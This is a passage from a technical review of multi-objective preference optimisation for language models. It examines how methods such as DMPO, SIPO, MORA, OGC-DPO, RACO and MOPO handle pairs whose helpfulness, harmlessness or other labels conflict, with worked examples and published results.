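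Tsoi and Dönmez's experiments show how much the choice of training pairs can matter. They retrained the reward model for concision using only pairs in which the more concise response was also the more helpful one. With a weight of 0.1 on helpfulness, the resulting policy scored 0.691 on helpfulness, compared with 0.609 when the reward model had trained on all the jointly labelled pairs. But its verbosity score of 0.419 was almost the same as the reference model's 0.420, so the reward model had apparently learned something closer to helpfulness than to concision. The training sets also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the conflicting pairs.

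Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can cause errors if its scores are on the wrong scale. In our example, if the reward model gives a gap of −5 where the true gap is −1, the condition becomes $2m + 5 = 4$, so the margin is −0.5 and the wrong response wins. Reward models do differ in scale in practice. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that the scores from their own reward models differed by a factor of 5 from those of a public one, and multiplied them by 5 to match.

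Reinforcement learning on several rewards has the same difficulty. *MO-GRPO* (2025), which adapts GRPO to several objectives, identifies mismatched scales as the main way equal weighting fails. It therefore normalises each reward before adding them up. It also warns that equal weights can be a poor choice if some reward models are less reliable than others.

To make reward models comparable, Zhang and colleagues divide each estimated gap by a high quantile of that model's gaps, then limit the result to between −1 and 1. This stops one reward model from dominating, but a response that almost everyone judges more dangerous can then count the same as one that most people judge somewhat more dangerous. Rescaling also changes the effective weights, so equal weights then give the models equal influence for typical gaps, which may not be what the developer wants.

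### Small weights

The loss divides by $w_k$, so it works poorly when the labelled aspect has a small weight. With two aspects and $w_k = 0.1$, it multiplies the implicit-reward margin by 10 and the other aspect's gap by 9. A gap of 2 on the other aspect then produces a correction of +18 or −18.

If the other aspect favours the chosen response, the pair's weight in the gradient stays close to 1 until the margin approaches 1.8, dropping from 0.95 at a margin of 1.5 to 0.05 at 2.1. Because the gradient also contains the factor $1/w_k$, the first update for this pair is 20 times as large as in ordinary DPO. Optimizers that rescale their updates cancel part of this increase, but they can't smooth out the sudden drop in weight.

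If the other aspect favours the rejected response, the pair's weight is about 0.00000002. Conflicting pairs with large gaps therefore have practically no influence on training, although the right margin for them is strongly negative. The policy has to learn from other pairs to prefer the rejected response.

Zhou and colleagues and Tsoi and Dönmez both successfully trained policies with a weight of 0.1, so the problem may be mild at that level. If every aspect has labels, the developer can also avoid the problem by using the labels for the aspect with the largest weight and reward models for the rest. With two aspects, $w_k$ is then at least 0.5.

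### Trade-offs that a weighted sum can miss

MODPO has the same limits as the weighted sum. Among the four imaginary policies in the first section, no weight selected L, the compromise between K and M, although L was on the Pareto front.

Zhong and colleagues prove that if the policy can represent every possible distribution over responses, every point on the Pareto front is optimal for some choice of weights. Such a policy can respond like K with some probability and like M the rest of the time, and its average reward on each aspect is the corresponding mixture of theirs. The set of achievable average rewards is therefore convex. L would no longer be on the front, because an equal mixture of K and M beats it.

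Their proof treats the RLHF objective for a mixture of two policies as the weighted average of the objectives for each policy. This is true of the rewards but not quite true of the KL penalty, which for a mixture is at most the weighted average and usually less. A smaller penalty only raises the mixture's objective, so the conclusion holds.

A real network may be unable to represent the mixtures, which can leave some compromises out of reach. A weighted sum of rewards also cannot express some goals, such as a rule that no amount of helpfulness can make up for serious harm in a response. Zhou and colleagues list this as a limitation, since they assume that people's preferences combine linearly.

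Even when every compromise is optimal for some weight, that weight can be hard to find. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with the same scores as K (9 on helpfulness, 2 on harmlessness) and M (3 and 9), and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With a weight of $w$ on helpfulness, the optimal policy chooses the first response with probability

$$\sigma\left(\frac{13w - 7}{\beta}\right).$$

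With $\beta = 1$, this probability rises from 1% to 99% as $w$ goes from 0.18 to 0.89. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change happens between 0.50 and 0.57. At this lower $\beta$, a developer who tried weights in steps of 0.2, as Zhou and colleagues did, would see the policy switch from almost always giving the harmless response at 0.4 to almost always giving the helpful one at 0.6. The change is more gradual across many prompts, because the switch happens at a different weight for each.

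## Should conflicting pairs be dropped, rewritten or sought out?

MODPO and DMPO change the loss and keep the data as it is. Other methods keep a loss close to ordinary DPO and change the data by dropping conflicting pairs, writing new responses or prompts, or deliberately collecting labels on pairs that conflict. Dropping conflicting pairs raised overall win rates in one set of experiments and lowered the average reward in another. The effect seems to depend largely on whether a conflict comes from a misleading label or a real trade-off.

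### Keeping the pairs with the most agreement

Zhang and colleagues proposed DMPO, but they recommend a simpler method. It uses the correction term only to choose pairs, then trains on them with ordinary DPO.

Each pair has a label on one aspect. A small reward model (Llama-3.2-3B in the main experiments) learns all the aspects from 30% of the labels, with a different instruction for each aspect. It then scores both responses in each pair on the unlabelled aspects. The gaps between the two responses' rewards, each rescaled to between −1 and 1, add up to the pair's correction term. The developer keeps the pairs with the largest correction terms, meaning those with the most negative preference divergence.

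Suppose a label favours response A on truthfulness. If the reward model scores A higher by 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.6 on honesty but lower by 0.1 on instruction-following, the correction term is 1.3 and the pair is probably kept. With gaps of −0.7, −0.5 and 0.2 on the same aspects, the term is −1.0 and the pair is dropped. With gaps of 0.1 on all three, the term is only 0.3, so the pair may also be dropped, even though the aspects don't conflict.

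The method therefore selects for clear differences as well as agreement. If 10% of pairs conflict and the developer discards 70% of all pairs, at least six in seven of the discarded pairs do not conflict.

Reward models often overrate long responses, which can distort the choice of pairs. Without a correction for length, the method strongly favoured pairs in which the chosen response was much longer than the rejected one. Zhang and colleagues therefore balance the reward model's training data between pairs in which the longer response was preferred and pairs in which the shorter one was. They also subtract a length penalty from the reward gap in both training and scoring.

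In theory, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, this penalty should not affect the score, because training fits the reward gap minus the penalty to the labels and that difference is then used as the score. With limited training, the penalty may still discourage the model from relying on length. In a test with Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, the final policy's win rate was 11.7% without the penalty, 13.8% with the default penalty and 11.9% with a penalty 100 times larger.

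### The selection theorem

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for their choice of pairs. Suppose a developer can train on only 30% of the pairs, using ordinary DPO, but wants the lowest DMPO loss on the whole dataset. They prove that keeping the pairs with the largest correction terms minimises both an upper and a lower bound on that loss.

For a single pair, the DMPO loss is $-\log \sigma(nm - c)$, where $n$ is the number of aspects, $m$ is the implicit-reward margin and $c$ is the correction term. With four aspects, raising the margin from 0 to 0.5 lowers the loss from 2.13 to 0.69 for a pair with $c = 2$, but only from 0.13 to 0.02 for a pair with $c = -2$. The same increase in margin lowers the loss 13 times as much on the first pair, so that pair is the better one to train on.

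The theorem assumes that the trained policy's margins on the selected pairs lie between $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$, and that its average margin on the other pairs is at most $m_0$. It also assumes a limit on the average loss on those other pairs. If the rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the remaining condition is

$$\frac{2(n-1)}{n} R \le m_{\max} - m_0.$$

With four aspects and $R = 1$, the difference on the right must be at least 1.5. This is easy to satisfy because $m_{\max}$ is only an upper limit, so one can choose a larger value, though this loosens the lower bound.

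Other assumptions are more restrictive. The proof of the upper bound requires $m_{\min}$ to be positive, which means that the policy ranks every selected pair correctly, but the theorem does not state this condition. The proof also uses the same limits whichever pairs the developer selects, although a policy trained on clear agreements may generalise differently from one trained on a random sample. The pairs that minimise the two bounds need not minimise the loss itself. The theorem makes the method plausible, but experiments are needed to show that it works.

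### What selection achieved

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 63,452 UltraFeedback pairs. Each pair consisted of the response with the highest average rating and another response to the same prompt, chosen at random. The next table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. Length control adjusts for the judge's preference for long responses. The conflict rate is the share of pairs whose label differs from the overall judgement.

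| Training | Win rate, 10% conflict | Win rate, 30% conflict | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 14.0% | 14.0% | 0 |
| DPO, all pairs | 21.1% | 16.4% | 33.6 |
| DMPO, all pairs | 24.7% | 21.0% | 42.1 |
| DPO, all pairs relabelled by GPT-4's overall score | 20.0% | 20.0% | 33.6 |
| DPO, all pairs relabelled by average rating | 22.2% | 22.2% | 33.6 |
| DPO, random 30% | 19.6% | 18.8% | 10.1 |
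| DPO, 30% chosen by a single reward model | 23.3% | 21.8% | 16.2 |
| DPO, 30% with most agreement (estimated) | 26.1% | 24.7% | 18.6 |
| DPO, 30% with most agreement (GPT-4's ratings) | 25.4% | 25.0% | 10.1 |

At 30% conflict, keeping the pairs with the most agreement raised the win rate from 16.4% to 24.7% and cut computing time by almost half, even including the time spent on the reward model. Training on the 30% of pairs with the least agreement left the model worse than it was before DPO.

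Removing conflicts can't explain the whole improvement. Relabelling every pair by its average rating also removes conflicts with the average, but DPO on all the relabelled pairs reached only 22.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some pairs are too ambiguous or difficult for the model to learn from, even with consistent labels. Shorter training may also help, since a random 30% of the pairs did better than the full dataset at 30% conflict. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language* (2026) likewise reports better alignment with less data across several benchmarks and model families.

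Another comparison used the single reward model, which was trained on all the labels together without information about which aspect each label concerned. The developer kept the pairs where the model's ranking matched the label. At 30% conflict, this filtering achieved about two thirds of the improvement over DPO on all pairs. Such a model learns something like the average preference, so filtering with it also tends to remove labels that go against the other aspects.

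Selection also helped in other settings. With Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate rose from 15.6% with all pairs to 22.2% with selection. On HelpSteer, where Zhang and colleagues kept half of the pairs, it rose from 10.0% to 12.1% for Llama and from 10.6% to 13.0% for Qwen. Selection saved little computing time on HelpSteer, taking 8.7 GPU-hours compared with 10.0 for all pairs.

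They also tested a commercial use, writing sales scripts for hosts on Taobao Live, a Chinese shopping platform. A language model labelled 30,000 pairs for truthfulness, relevance, expressiveness or style. Each DPO-trained model was then compared with the model before DPO, on a scale where 1 means equally good and 2 means winning every comparison. The model trained on all pairs scored 1.33, the one trained on the half with the most agreement scored 1.53, and the one trained on the half with the least agreement scored 0.93.

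Selection's advantage over DMPO is less consistent. Zhang and colleagues also compared their Llama models with the one trained on GPT-4's overall scores, using five sets of prompts and Qwen2-Max as judge. At 10% conflict, DMPO on all pairs had a win score of 1.25 and selection had 1.24. At 30% conflict, selection was ahead by 1.21 to 1.09. Training on the 30% of pairs with the least agreement at that conflict level gave 0.47, compared with 0.64 before DPO. Judging with Qwen2-Max corrects for length less well than AlpacaEval 2 does.

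All these tests measure overall quality, so a policy could have become more helpful and less truthful without the win rate showing it. The method also gives every aspect equal weight when it selects pairs, so a developer who wants to put truthfulness first would have to change the selection too.

### Writing a response that beats both

In SIPO (Self-Improvement DPO framework towards Pareto Optimality), Li and colleagues keep the prompts of conflicting pairs but add new responses. If response A is more helpful and response B is more harmless, they look for a response C that beats both on both aspects. They then train on two new pairs, with C preferred to A and C preferred to B, neither of which conflicts.

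The method first trains one DPO policy for each aspect. It then combines the policies' next-token probabilities using several sets of weights and generates a response with each set. A combination of the policies reviews each response for flaws on each aspect, and the model uses the review to revise the response.

The method next filters the new responses, keeping only those with a higher implicit reward than both originals under all the policies and merged versions of them. If several responses pass, the one with the highest average reward becomes C. Each aspect's policy then trains on the new pairs, with an extra loss term that directly raises the probability of C.

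Li and colleagues' formula for the implicit reward leaves out the reference model, which usually makes rankings less accurate. Even so, filtering the revised responses matters. Choosing the same number at random hurt results more than skipping the revision stage did. On HelpSteer, some of the resulting policies did worse than a combination of the original policies without further training.

On BeaverTails, SIPO improved the helpfulness reward by 2.1 and the harmlessness reward by 3.0 on average. It also had a better Pareto front than MODPO, DPO soups and loss weighting on both BeaverTails and HelpSteer. Another round of training on the original pairs gave the worst results of the alternatives tested, so the gain didn't come only from longer training.

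But the new responses didn't always beat both originals. Li and colleagues scored them with separate reward models and compared each average with that of the better original on the same aspect:

| Dataset | Aspect | New responses compared with the better original |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Helpfulness | −11.75% |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness | +96.83% |
| HelpSteer | Correctness | +6.03% |
| HelpSteer | Verbosity | +27.44% |

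On BeaverTails, the new responses were much more harmless but somewhat less helpful than the originals preferred for helpfulness. This makes sense for prompts written to provoke harmful answers. If full lock-picking instructions count as the most helpful response, no safer response can be more helpful. Rewriting works best when both originals are poor, as many may be in BeaverTails because a weak model wrote them. Training on the new responses still improved the Pareto front, mainly in helpfulness when compared with combining the original policies.

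When Li and colleagues applied SIPO to pairs that didn't conflict, it didn't improve the results and sometimes did worse than combining the original policies. This suggests that the benefit on conflicting pairs doesn't come merely from adding new responses. However, reward models judged all the results, and each experiment had only two aspects. SIPO also requires generating, reviewing and revising many responses, and Li and colleagues stopped after one round because of the cost.

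### Writing prompts that need both aspects

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the prompts. Safety datasets are full of harmful requests and helpfulness datasets are full of ordinary ones, so mixing them yields few prompts that need a response that is both safe and helpful. A stock refusal with almost no information succeeds on the safety prompts, so the model learns it as a shortcut and may then refuse the same way elsewhere.

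They found signs of this by sampling responses from a model and having language models judge them. On safety prompts, over 30% of responses received the lowest of five helpfulness scores. Increasing the number of samples per prompt from 16 to 64 did not make high scores more common. On ordinary prompts, the share of responses that received one of the top two scores changed by less than 2%.

They conclude that the prompt limits how helpful a safe response can be. Their training results partly support this. DPO training on safety and helpfulness prompts together gave helpfulness win rates of 54.4% with 16 samples per prompt, 53.0% with 32 and 54.3% with 64. Training on one kind of prompt after the other gave 39.6%, 34.4% and 46.4%, respectively. These differences don't suggest a fixed limit, although they could be noise.

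MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation) looks for prompts on which the model's responses have low average helpfulness. A language model merges each of these with a prompt of the other kind in several ways. For example, it might combine a question about picking locks with a request for household advice, so that a bare refusal would be a poor response: "I keep locking myself out. How can I get back in legally, and which cheap locks should I replace because burglars open them easily?"

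The model being trained then writes several responses to each new prompt. Huang and colleagues keep only prompts that lead to both safe and unsafe responses. For each original prompt, they choose the version with the largest helpfulness gap between its most helpful safe response and its least helpful unsafe response. Those two become the chosen and rejected responses of the new pair.

The new prompts involve both aspects, but as long as that gap is positive, the chosen response is both safer and more helpful, so the pairs don't conflict. This makes MORA closer to SIPO than to methods that train on conflicting preferences.

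Huang and colleagues replaced their ordinary safety data with 5,856 of these new pairs. They then trained a Llama 3 model on the new pairs together with UltraFeedback pairs for helpfulness:

| Method | Harmless responses | Win rate on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| DPO soups | 60.4% | 67.3% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
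| Pairs chosen by rejection sampling | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

Rejection sampling, which generates many responses and keeps only suitable ones, made the model almost as harmless as MORA did, but MORA had a clearer advantage in helpfulness. When Huang and colleagues trained for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness in sequence, MORA did better than ordinary DPO on all three with UltraFeedback. With HelpSteer2, DPO had a slightly higher helpfulness win rate (72.9% versus 72.5%), but only 51.9% of its responses were harmless, compared with 99.9% for MORA.

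MORA is meant to teach a policy to answer the safe part of a mixed request and decline the rest, but the tests don't directly measure this ability. The harmlessness score comes from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests where a stock refusal counts as a success, and the helpfulness score comes from ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. Higher helpfulness on ordinary prompts suggests that the policy wrongly refuses less often, but it could also come from the extra data.

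### Choosing which labels to collect

Labelling every pair on every aspect is expensive. Active learning tries to save money by collecting the labels likely to change the model most. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to each combination of a pair and an aspect, so a pair may get a helpfulness label without getting a harmlessness label.

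For each aspect $k$, a small add-on to a language model estimates the probability $p_k$ that a label would favour the first response. The policy's implicit rewards give its own probability $q$ for the same preference. Before anyone provides the label, the expected gradient of the DPO loss is

$$(q - p_k)\,\nabla_\theta m_\theta,$$

where $m_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the first response minus that of the second. If the policy already agrees with the likely label, the expected gradient is close to zero and the label is probably not worth buying. The method, OGC-DPO, multiplies the size of $q - p_k$ by a measure of how different the gradient's direction is from those of earlier labels on the same aspect. It then asks for the labels with the highest scores.

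Here are four invented pairs:

| Pair | $p$ for helpfulness | $p$ for harmlessness | Policy's $q$ | Difference from $q$ on each aspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspects agree, policy has learned this | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Aspects agree, policy is undecided | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Strong conflict | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Weak conflict | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

Training can bring the difference down to zero on both aspects when they agree, but not when they strongly conflict. Moving $q$ towards 0.90 brings it closer to the helpfulness estimate but further from the harmlessness estimate, so at least one difference is always 0.40 or more. Under this method, a strong conflict is informative until training has covered similar directions. A weak conflict is uninformative because neither label is likely to change the policy much.

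But a large expected gradient isn't always useful. In the strong conflict above, the expected gradients for the two aspects are equal in size and opposite in direction, so they cancel on average if the developer buys both labels and simply adds the losses. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores direction. They combined the gradients using a method designed for conflicting objectives, so the benefit of these pairs may depend on how the policy trains on them.

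OGC-DPO was tested with three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. In each of six rounds, the current policy wrote responses for 3,000 new pairs, and reward models provided 300 labels. The labels to collect in the first round were chosen at random. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, OGC-DPO had a higher average reward than random selection and two other active-learning methods.

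The gains were clearest on PKU-SafeRLHF, where Qwen3.5-9B reached an average reward of 10.72, compared with 9.37 for random labels. On HelpSteer, the same model scored 69.55, compared with 69.46 for random labels, and the standard deviation across three evaluation runs was about 0.15.

Conflicting pairs made up 50% to 60% of the pairs that OGC-DPO selected on PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% on UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% on HelpSteer. When Vu and colleagues excluded all conflicting pairs and used the same budget on the others, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset. For two of the models, it fell most on PKU-SafeRLHF.

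Nine results in the same direction are unlikely to be chance, though most of the differences were small. Excluding conflicting pairs also left fewer pairs to choose from, which could explain part of the decline. The experiment supports keeping conflicting pairs available for selection. It doesn't show that the score identifies the informative ones, because Vu and colleagues didn't directly compare informative conflicts with uninformative ones.

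### Misleading labels and real trade-offs

Zhang and colleagues found that the pairs with the least agreement made their policy worse, while Vu and colleagues found that excluding conflicting pairs made theirs worse. These results are compatible because the two experiments use the labels for different purposes.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, each pair has one label, and ordinary DPO treats it as a judgment of the whole response. A truthfulness label that disagrees with the other three aspects is then misleading, even if it is correct about truthfulness. They define conflict as arising mainly from poor data quality, not from inherent trade-offs between aspects. The win rate also measures overall quality, so learning from these exceptions does little to improve a policy's score.

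Vu and colleagues used reward models both to label the pairs and to evaluate the policies. A conflicting label therefore always agrees with the evaluation score for that aspect. The method also uses the labels for each aspect separately. With human labels, some apparent conflicts would be mistakes, and a method that looks for large disagreements could use part of its budget on those mislabelled pairs.

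There is also a theoretical reason to expect some filtering to work. Shirali and colleagues showed that unanimous labels can reveal which response has the higher average reward, but only if labels vary between labellers. If every labeller finds lock-picking instructions more helpful and a refusal safer, the labels for that pair are never unanimous, and dropping the pair means the policy's behaviour on that prompt depends on what it learned from other prompts.

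Dropping conflicting pairs also narrows the range of trade-offs a developer can choose from later, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiments on conflict rates. This matters little to a developer who wants a single general-purpose model that weights all aspects equally, but one who wants to offer both a cautious and a more permissive version needs pairs that show how the two should differ.

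## Can a different training procedure stop one criterion from being sacrificed?

A developer who keeps the conflicting pairs can still change how the policy learns from them. RACO corrects each training step so that it does less damage to the aspect with the smaller weight. MOPO sets a minimum for every aspect but one, and 2D-DPO scores responses sentence by sentence. All three outperformed most of the methods they were compared with in published tests. But no procedure can fit both labels when the preferred response in a pair differs between two aspects, and RACO's gains probably come largely from pairs where the same response is preferred on every aspect.

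### When gradients conflict

The gradient of an aspect's DPO loss is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the gradients of two aspects point in partly opposite directions, a step that lowers one loss can raise the other.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients for the two aspects are

$$g_1 = (1.25,\ 1), \qquad g_2 = (-3,\ 1).$$

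Lowering the first parameter reduces the loss for aspect 1 but raises the loss for aspect 2. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, loss weighting follows the weighted gradient $g_0 = 0.8\,g_1 + 0.2\,g_2 = (0.4,\ 1)$. For a small step, each loss falls by the learning rate times the inner product of its own gradient with $g_0$. These products are 1.5 and −0.2, so the loss for aspect 1 falls and the loss for aspect 2 rises. Lowering only the second parameter would have reduced both losses.

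### How RACO corrects a step

Chen and colleagues designed RACO (Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives) to find steps like that. It adapts conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), a method for training one network on several tasks. Each step of RACO works as follows:

1. Compute a separate DPO loss and gradient for each aspect on a batch of pairs.
2. Add up the gradients, each multiplied by the user's weight, to get $g_0$.
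3. Among all directions within a distance of $c\|g_0\|$ from $g_0$, find the one that most improves whichever aspect improves least. Here $c$ is a number between 0 and 1 that limits the correction. The answer is $g_0$ plus a mixture of the aspects' gradients, and the shares in that mixture are the correction weights $p_i$.
4. Clip each correction weight so that it is no larger than the user's weight $w_i$ for that aspect.
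5. Rescale the clipped mixture to length $c\|g_0\|$, add it to $g_0$, and move the parameters in the opposite direction.

The corrected gradient is therefore

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\tilde g}{\|\tilde g\|}, \qquad \tilde g = \sum_i \min(p_i, w_i)\, g_i.$$

In the example with $c = 0.4$, the correction weights are 0.12 and 0.88. Clipping leaves the first unchanged and cuts the second to 0.2. The table shows the change in each loss for a small step, divided by the learning rate.

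| Method | Gradient used | Aspect 1 loss | Aspect 2 loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss weighting | (0.40, 1.00) | −1.50 | +0.20 | −1.16 |
| CAGrad, without clipping | (0.00, 1.16) | −1.16 | −1.16 | −1.16 |
| RACO | (0.05, 1.25) | −1.31 | −1.11 | −1.27 |

Without clipping, both aspects improve equally, although the user wanted aspect 1 to count four times as much. Clipping restores some of that priority. (RACO's lead on the weighted loss comes from taking a longer step. Among steps of equal length, loss weighting always lowers the weighted loss fastest.)

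Chen and colleagues saw the same over-correction in real training with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, where CAGrad gave a large correction weight to the less important aspect. Clipping helped most when the weights were uneven like this and made little difference when they were equal.

RACO needs no reward model, but it has to compute a separate gradient for every aspect at every step. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each gradient takes about 16 gigabytes at 16-bit precision. The developer also has to choose $c$. Chen and colleagues used 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama chat models, 0.7 for the Gemma chat model and 0.8 for the base models.

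### Tests on summaries and safety

Chen and colleagues compared RACO with loss weighting and with AMoPO, which also uses no reward models and combines the aspects' losses with weights that adapt during training. They trained policies at five different values of the first aspect's weight, from 0.2 to 0.8.

One experiment compared RACO with AMoPO and loss weighting by training Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on Reddit summaries for quality and brevity. For held-out pairs of summaries, it measured the share of the pair's total probability that each policy gave to the preferred summary. With uneven weights, AMoPO and loss weighting generally improved the aspect with the larger weight at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the best Pareto front for both models. In another test, two judge models scored new summaries for quality and faithfulness to the original post, and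 RACO again did best, most clearly with uneven weights.

The BeaverTails experiments used chat and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, trained for helpfulness and harmlessness. Existing reward models scored the responses, and RACO generally achieved a better balance between the two. In one example from the paper, a user says they plan to break the brakes on someone's bicycle. The Gemma base model trained with AMoPO, at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, called this "a great plan", while the RACO version told the user not to do it and suggested a calm conversation.

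The direct comparisons were more mixed. GPT-5.1, told to put harmlessness first, compared RACO's responses with those of each baseline. RACO's win rates ranged from 43% to 79%. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, it won at least 53% of the time against both baselines on all four models. With weights of 0.2 and 0.5, its win rate fell below 50% in six comparisons, all on the Qwen base model or the Gemma chat model. Chen and colleagues explain that at high harmlessness weights, RACO trades a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness, which this judge would not favour. The percentages all fit 166 judgements per comparison. If that is the number, any win rate between about 42% and 58% is compatible with a tie, including all six losses and several of the wins.

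### Where can the gain come from?

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO can settle only at points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Such a point is also Pareto-critical, meaning that no very small step lowers every aspect's loss at once. But loss weighting minimises the same weighted loss, and ordinary gradient descent on it has the same guarantee.

The theorem also limits how large the gradient can still be. After $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the smallest squared length that the gradient has had so far is at most

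$$\frac{2 L_0}{\eta T (1 - c^2)},$$

where $L_0$ is the weighted loss before training. Setting $c = 0$ gives the bound for loss weighting, and setting $c = 0.8$ makes the bound 2.8 times as large. The proof uses only the fact that the correction is shorter than the weighted gradient, so it would work just as well for a correction in a random direction. The theorem therefore shows that the correction does no lasting harm, but not that it helps. A second theorem shows that clipping gives a better guaranteed decrease per step than CAGrad without clipping, but it doesn't compare RACO with loss weighting. Both results assume exact gradients, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no corresponding theorem for the small batches used in practice.

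On a single conflicting pair, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so RACO can't improve the direction of the update. Its correction always points against the weighted gradient and shortens it by the fraction $c$. With $c = 0.4$, each step is 60% as long as under loss weighting, so the policy moves toward the same margin, $\log(w_1/w_2)$, more slowly.

A small example by Chen and colleagues shows what this slower path does. It has two prompts, both with conflicting labels, and weights of 0.05 and 0.95. These are the losses after 100 steps:

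| Method | Aspect 1 loss (weight 0.05) | Aspect 2 loss (weight 0.95) | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Loss weighting | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad, without clipping | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

RACO sacrifices aspect 1 less than loss weighting does, but only because RACO has not yet reached the optimum, where the weighted loss is just under 0.20. A developer could get practically the same two losses from loss weighting with weights of 0.11 and 0.89, trained to convergence. On data like this, RACO's correction moves the policy along the same trade-off curve without improving the curve.

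Real datasets also contain pairs on which the aspects agree, and the path training takes can matter more for these. In the two-parameter example, the first parameter could stand for the margin on a conflicting pair and the second for the margin on an agreeing pair. RACO then changes the conflicting pair's margin much less than loss weighting does, and the agreeing pair's margin more. A larger margin always lowers the loss on an agreeing pair, so training always stops before it reaches an optimum. A method that learns more from agreeing pairs early on can therefore be ahead when training stops.

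The measure used for the Reddit summaries supports this explanation. On a conflicting pair, the shares for quality and brevity add up to 1 whatever the policy does. About 60% of the pairs conflict, so a policy can raise both averages only by doing better on the other 40%.

Shared parameters are another possible source. A real network uses the same parameters for every pair, and many settings of them may give almost the same weighted loss. The path training takes can then determine which of these settings it reaches, and some may generalise better than others. To separate this from the effect of early stopping, one could save loss-weighting policies at many points in training, for many weights, and check whether RACO still has the better front.

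### Setting a floor instead of a weight

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses minimum requirements instead of weights. Its method, MOPO (distinct from MODPO), improves one primary aspect as far as possible while keeping each of the others above a set minimum.

Let $q_k(y)$ be the average probability that response $y$ beats a response from the dataset on aspect $k$. With aspect 1 as the primary aspect and a floor $b_k$ for each other aspect, the problem for a given prompt is

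$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[q_1(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[q_k(y)\big] \ge b_k \ \text{ for } k \neq 1.$$

The solution has the same form as the optimal policy for a weighted sum:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[q_1(y) + \sum_{k \neq 1} \lambda_k\, q_k(y)\Big]\right).$$

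The multiplier $\lambda_k$ acts as the weight on aspect $k$, but training adjusts it. It rises while the aspect is below its floor and falls towards zero while the aspect is above that floor.

Suppose response A beats response B 90% of the time on helpfulness, and B beats A 90% of the time on harmlessness. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and $\beta = 0.2$. Against a random draw from the two, A wins 70% of the time on helpfulness and 30% on harmlessness, while B wins 30% and 70%. Without a floor on harmlessness, the optimal policy chooses A 88% of the time, and its average harmlessness win rate is 0.35. Raising that rate to a floor of 0.45 requires a multiplier of 0.74. The policy then chooses A 62.5% of the time, and its average helpfulness win rate falls from 0.65 to 0.55.

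The published derivation solves for the ratio between the new policy's probability and the reference model's, but it doesn't require the new probabilities to sum to 1. In our example with a multiplier of 0, its formula gives ratios of 12.2 for A and 1.6 for B. The estimated harmlessness is then 2.4, far above any possible floor, although the actual policy scores only 0.35. Unless the program rescales the ratios before checking the floors, it can wrongly report that a policy meets a floor.

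MOPO uses a cautious estimate of each secondary aspect because a limited dataset can make a policy look better than it is. The estimate is the lowest average found under small shifts in the distribution of responses. MOPO then trains the policy by supervised fine-tuning on the responses in the dataset, giving more weight to those with a high ratio.

Developers rarely know which floor to set, so every 500 steps MOPO resets the floors to 99.95% of an earlier policy's scores. Each floor therefore rises whenever its score does. At the same time, MOPO replaces the reference model with an earlier version of the policy, so $\beta$ limits how far the policy moves in each stage of training but no longer limits its total distance from the original model.

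### Results with floors

Agnihotri and colleagues trained five models on Anthropic's dialogue data, with helpfulness as the primary aspect and a floor on harmlessness. The table gives normalised rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order, averaged over five runs. PARM uses a reward model to steer responses while the policy generates them.

| Model | DPO on agreeing pairs | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
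|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.29, 0.26 |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.28, 0.26 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.38, 0.37 | 0.43, 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |

MOPO beat MODPO on both aspects with every model. Its lead over PARM was less consistent, and several of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. DPO trained only on pairs where the aspects agree did poorly, which is further evidence against dropping the conflicting pairs when the goal is to do well on each aspect.

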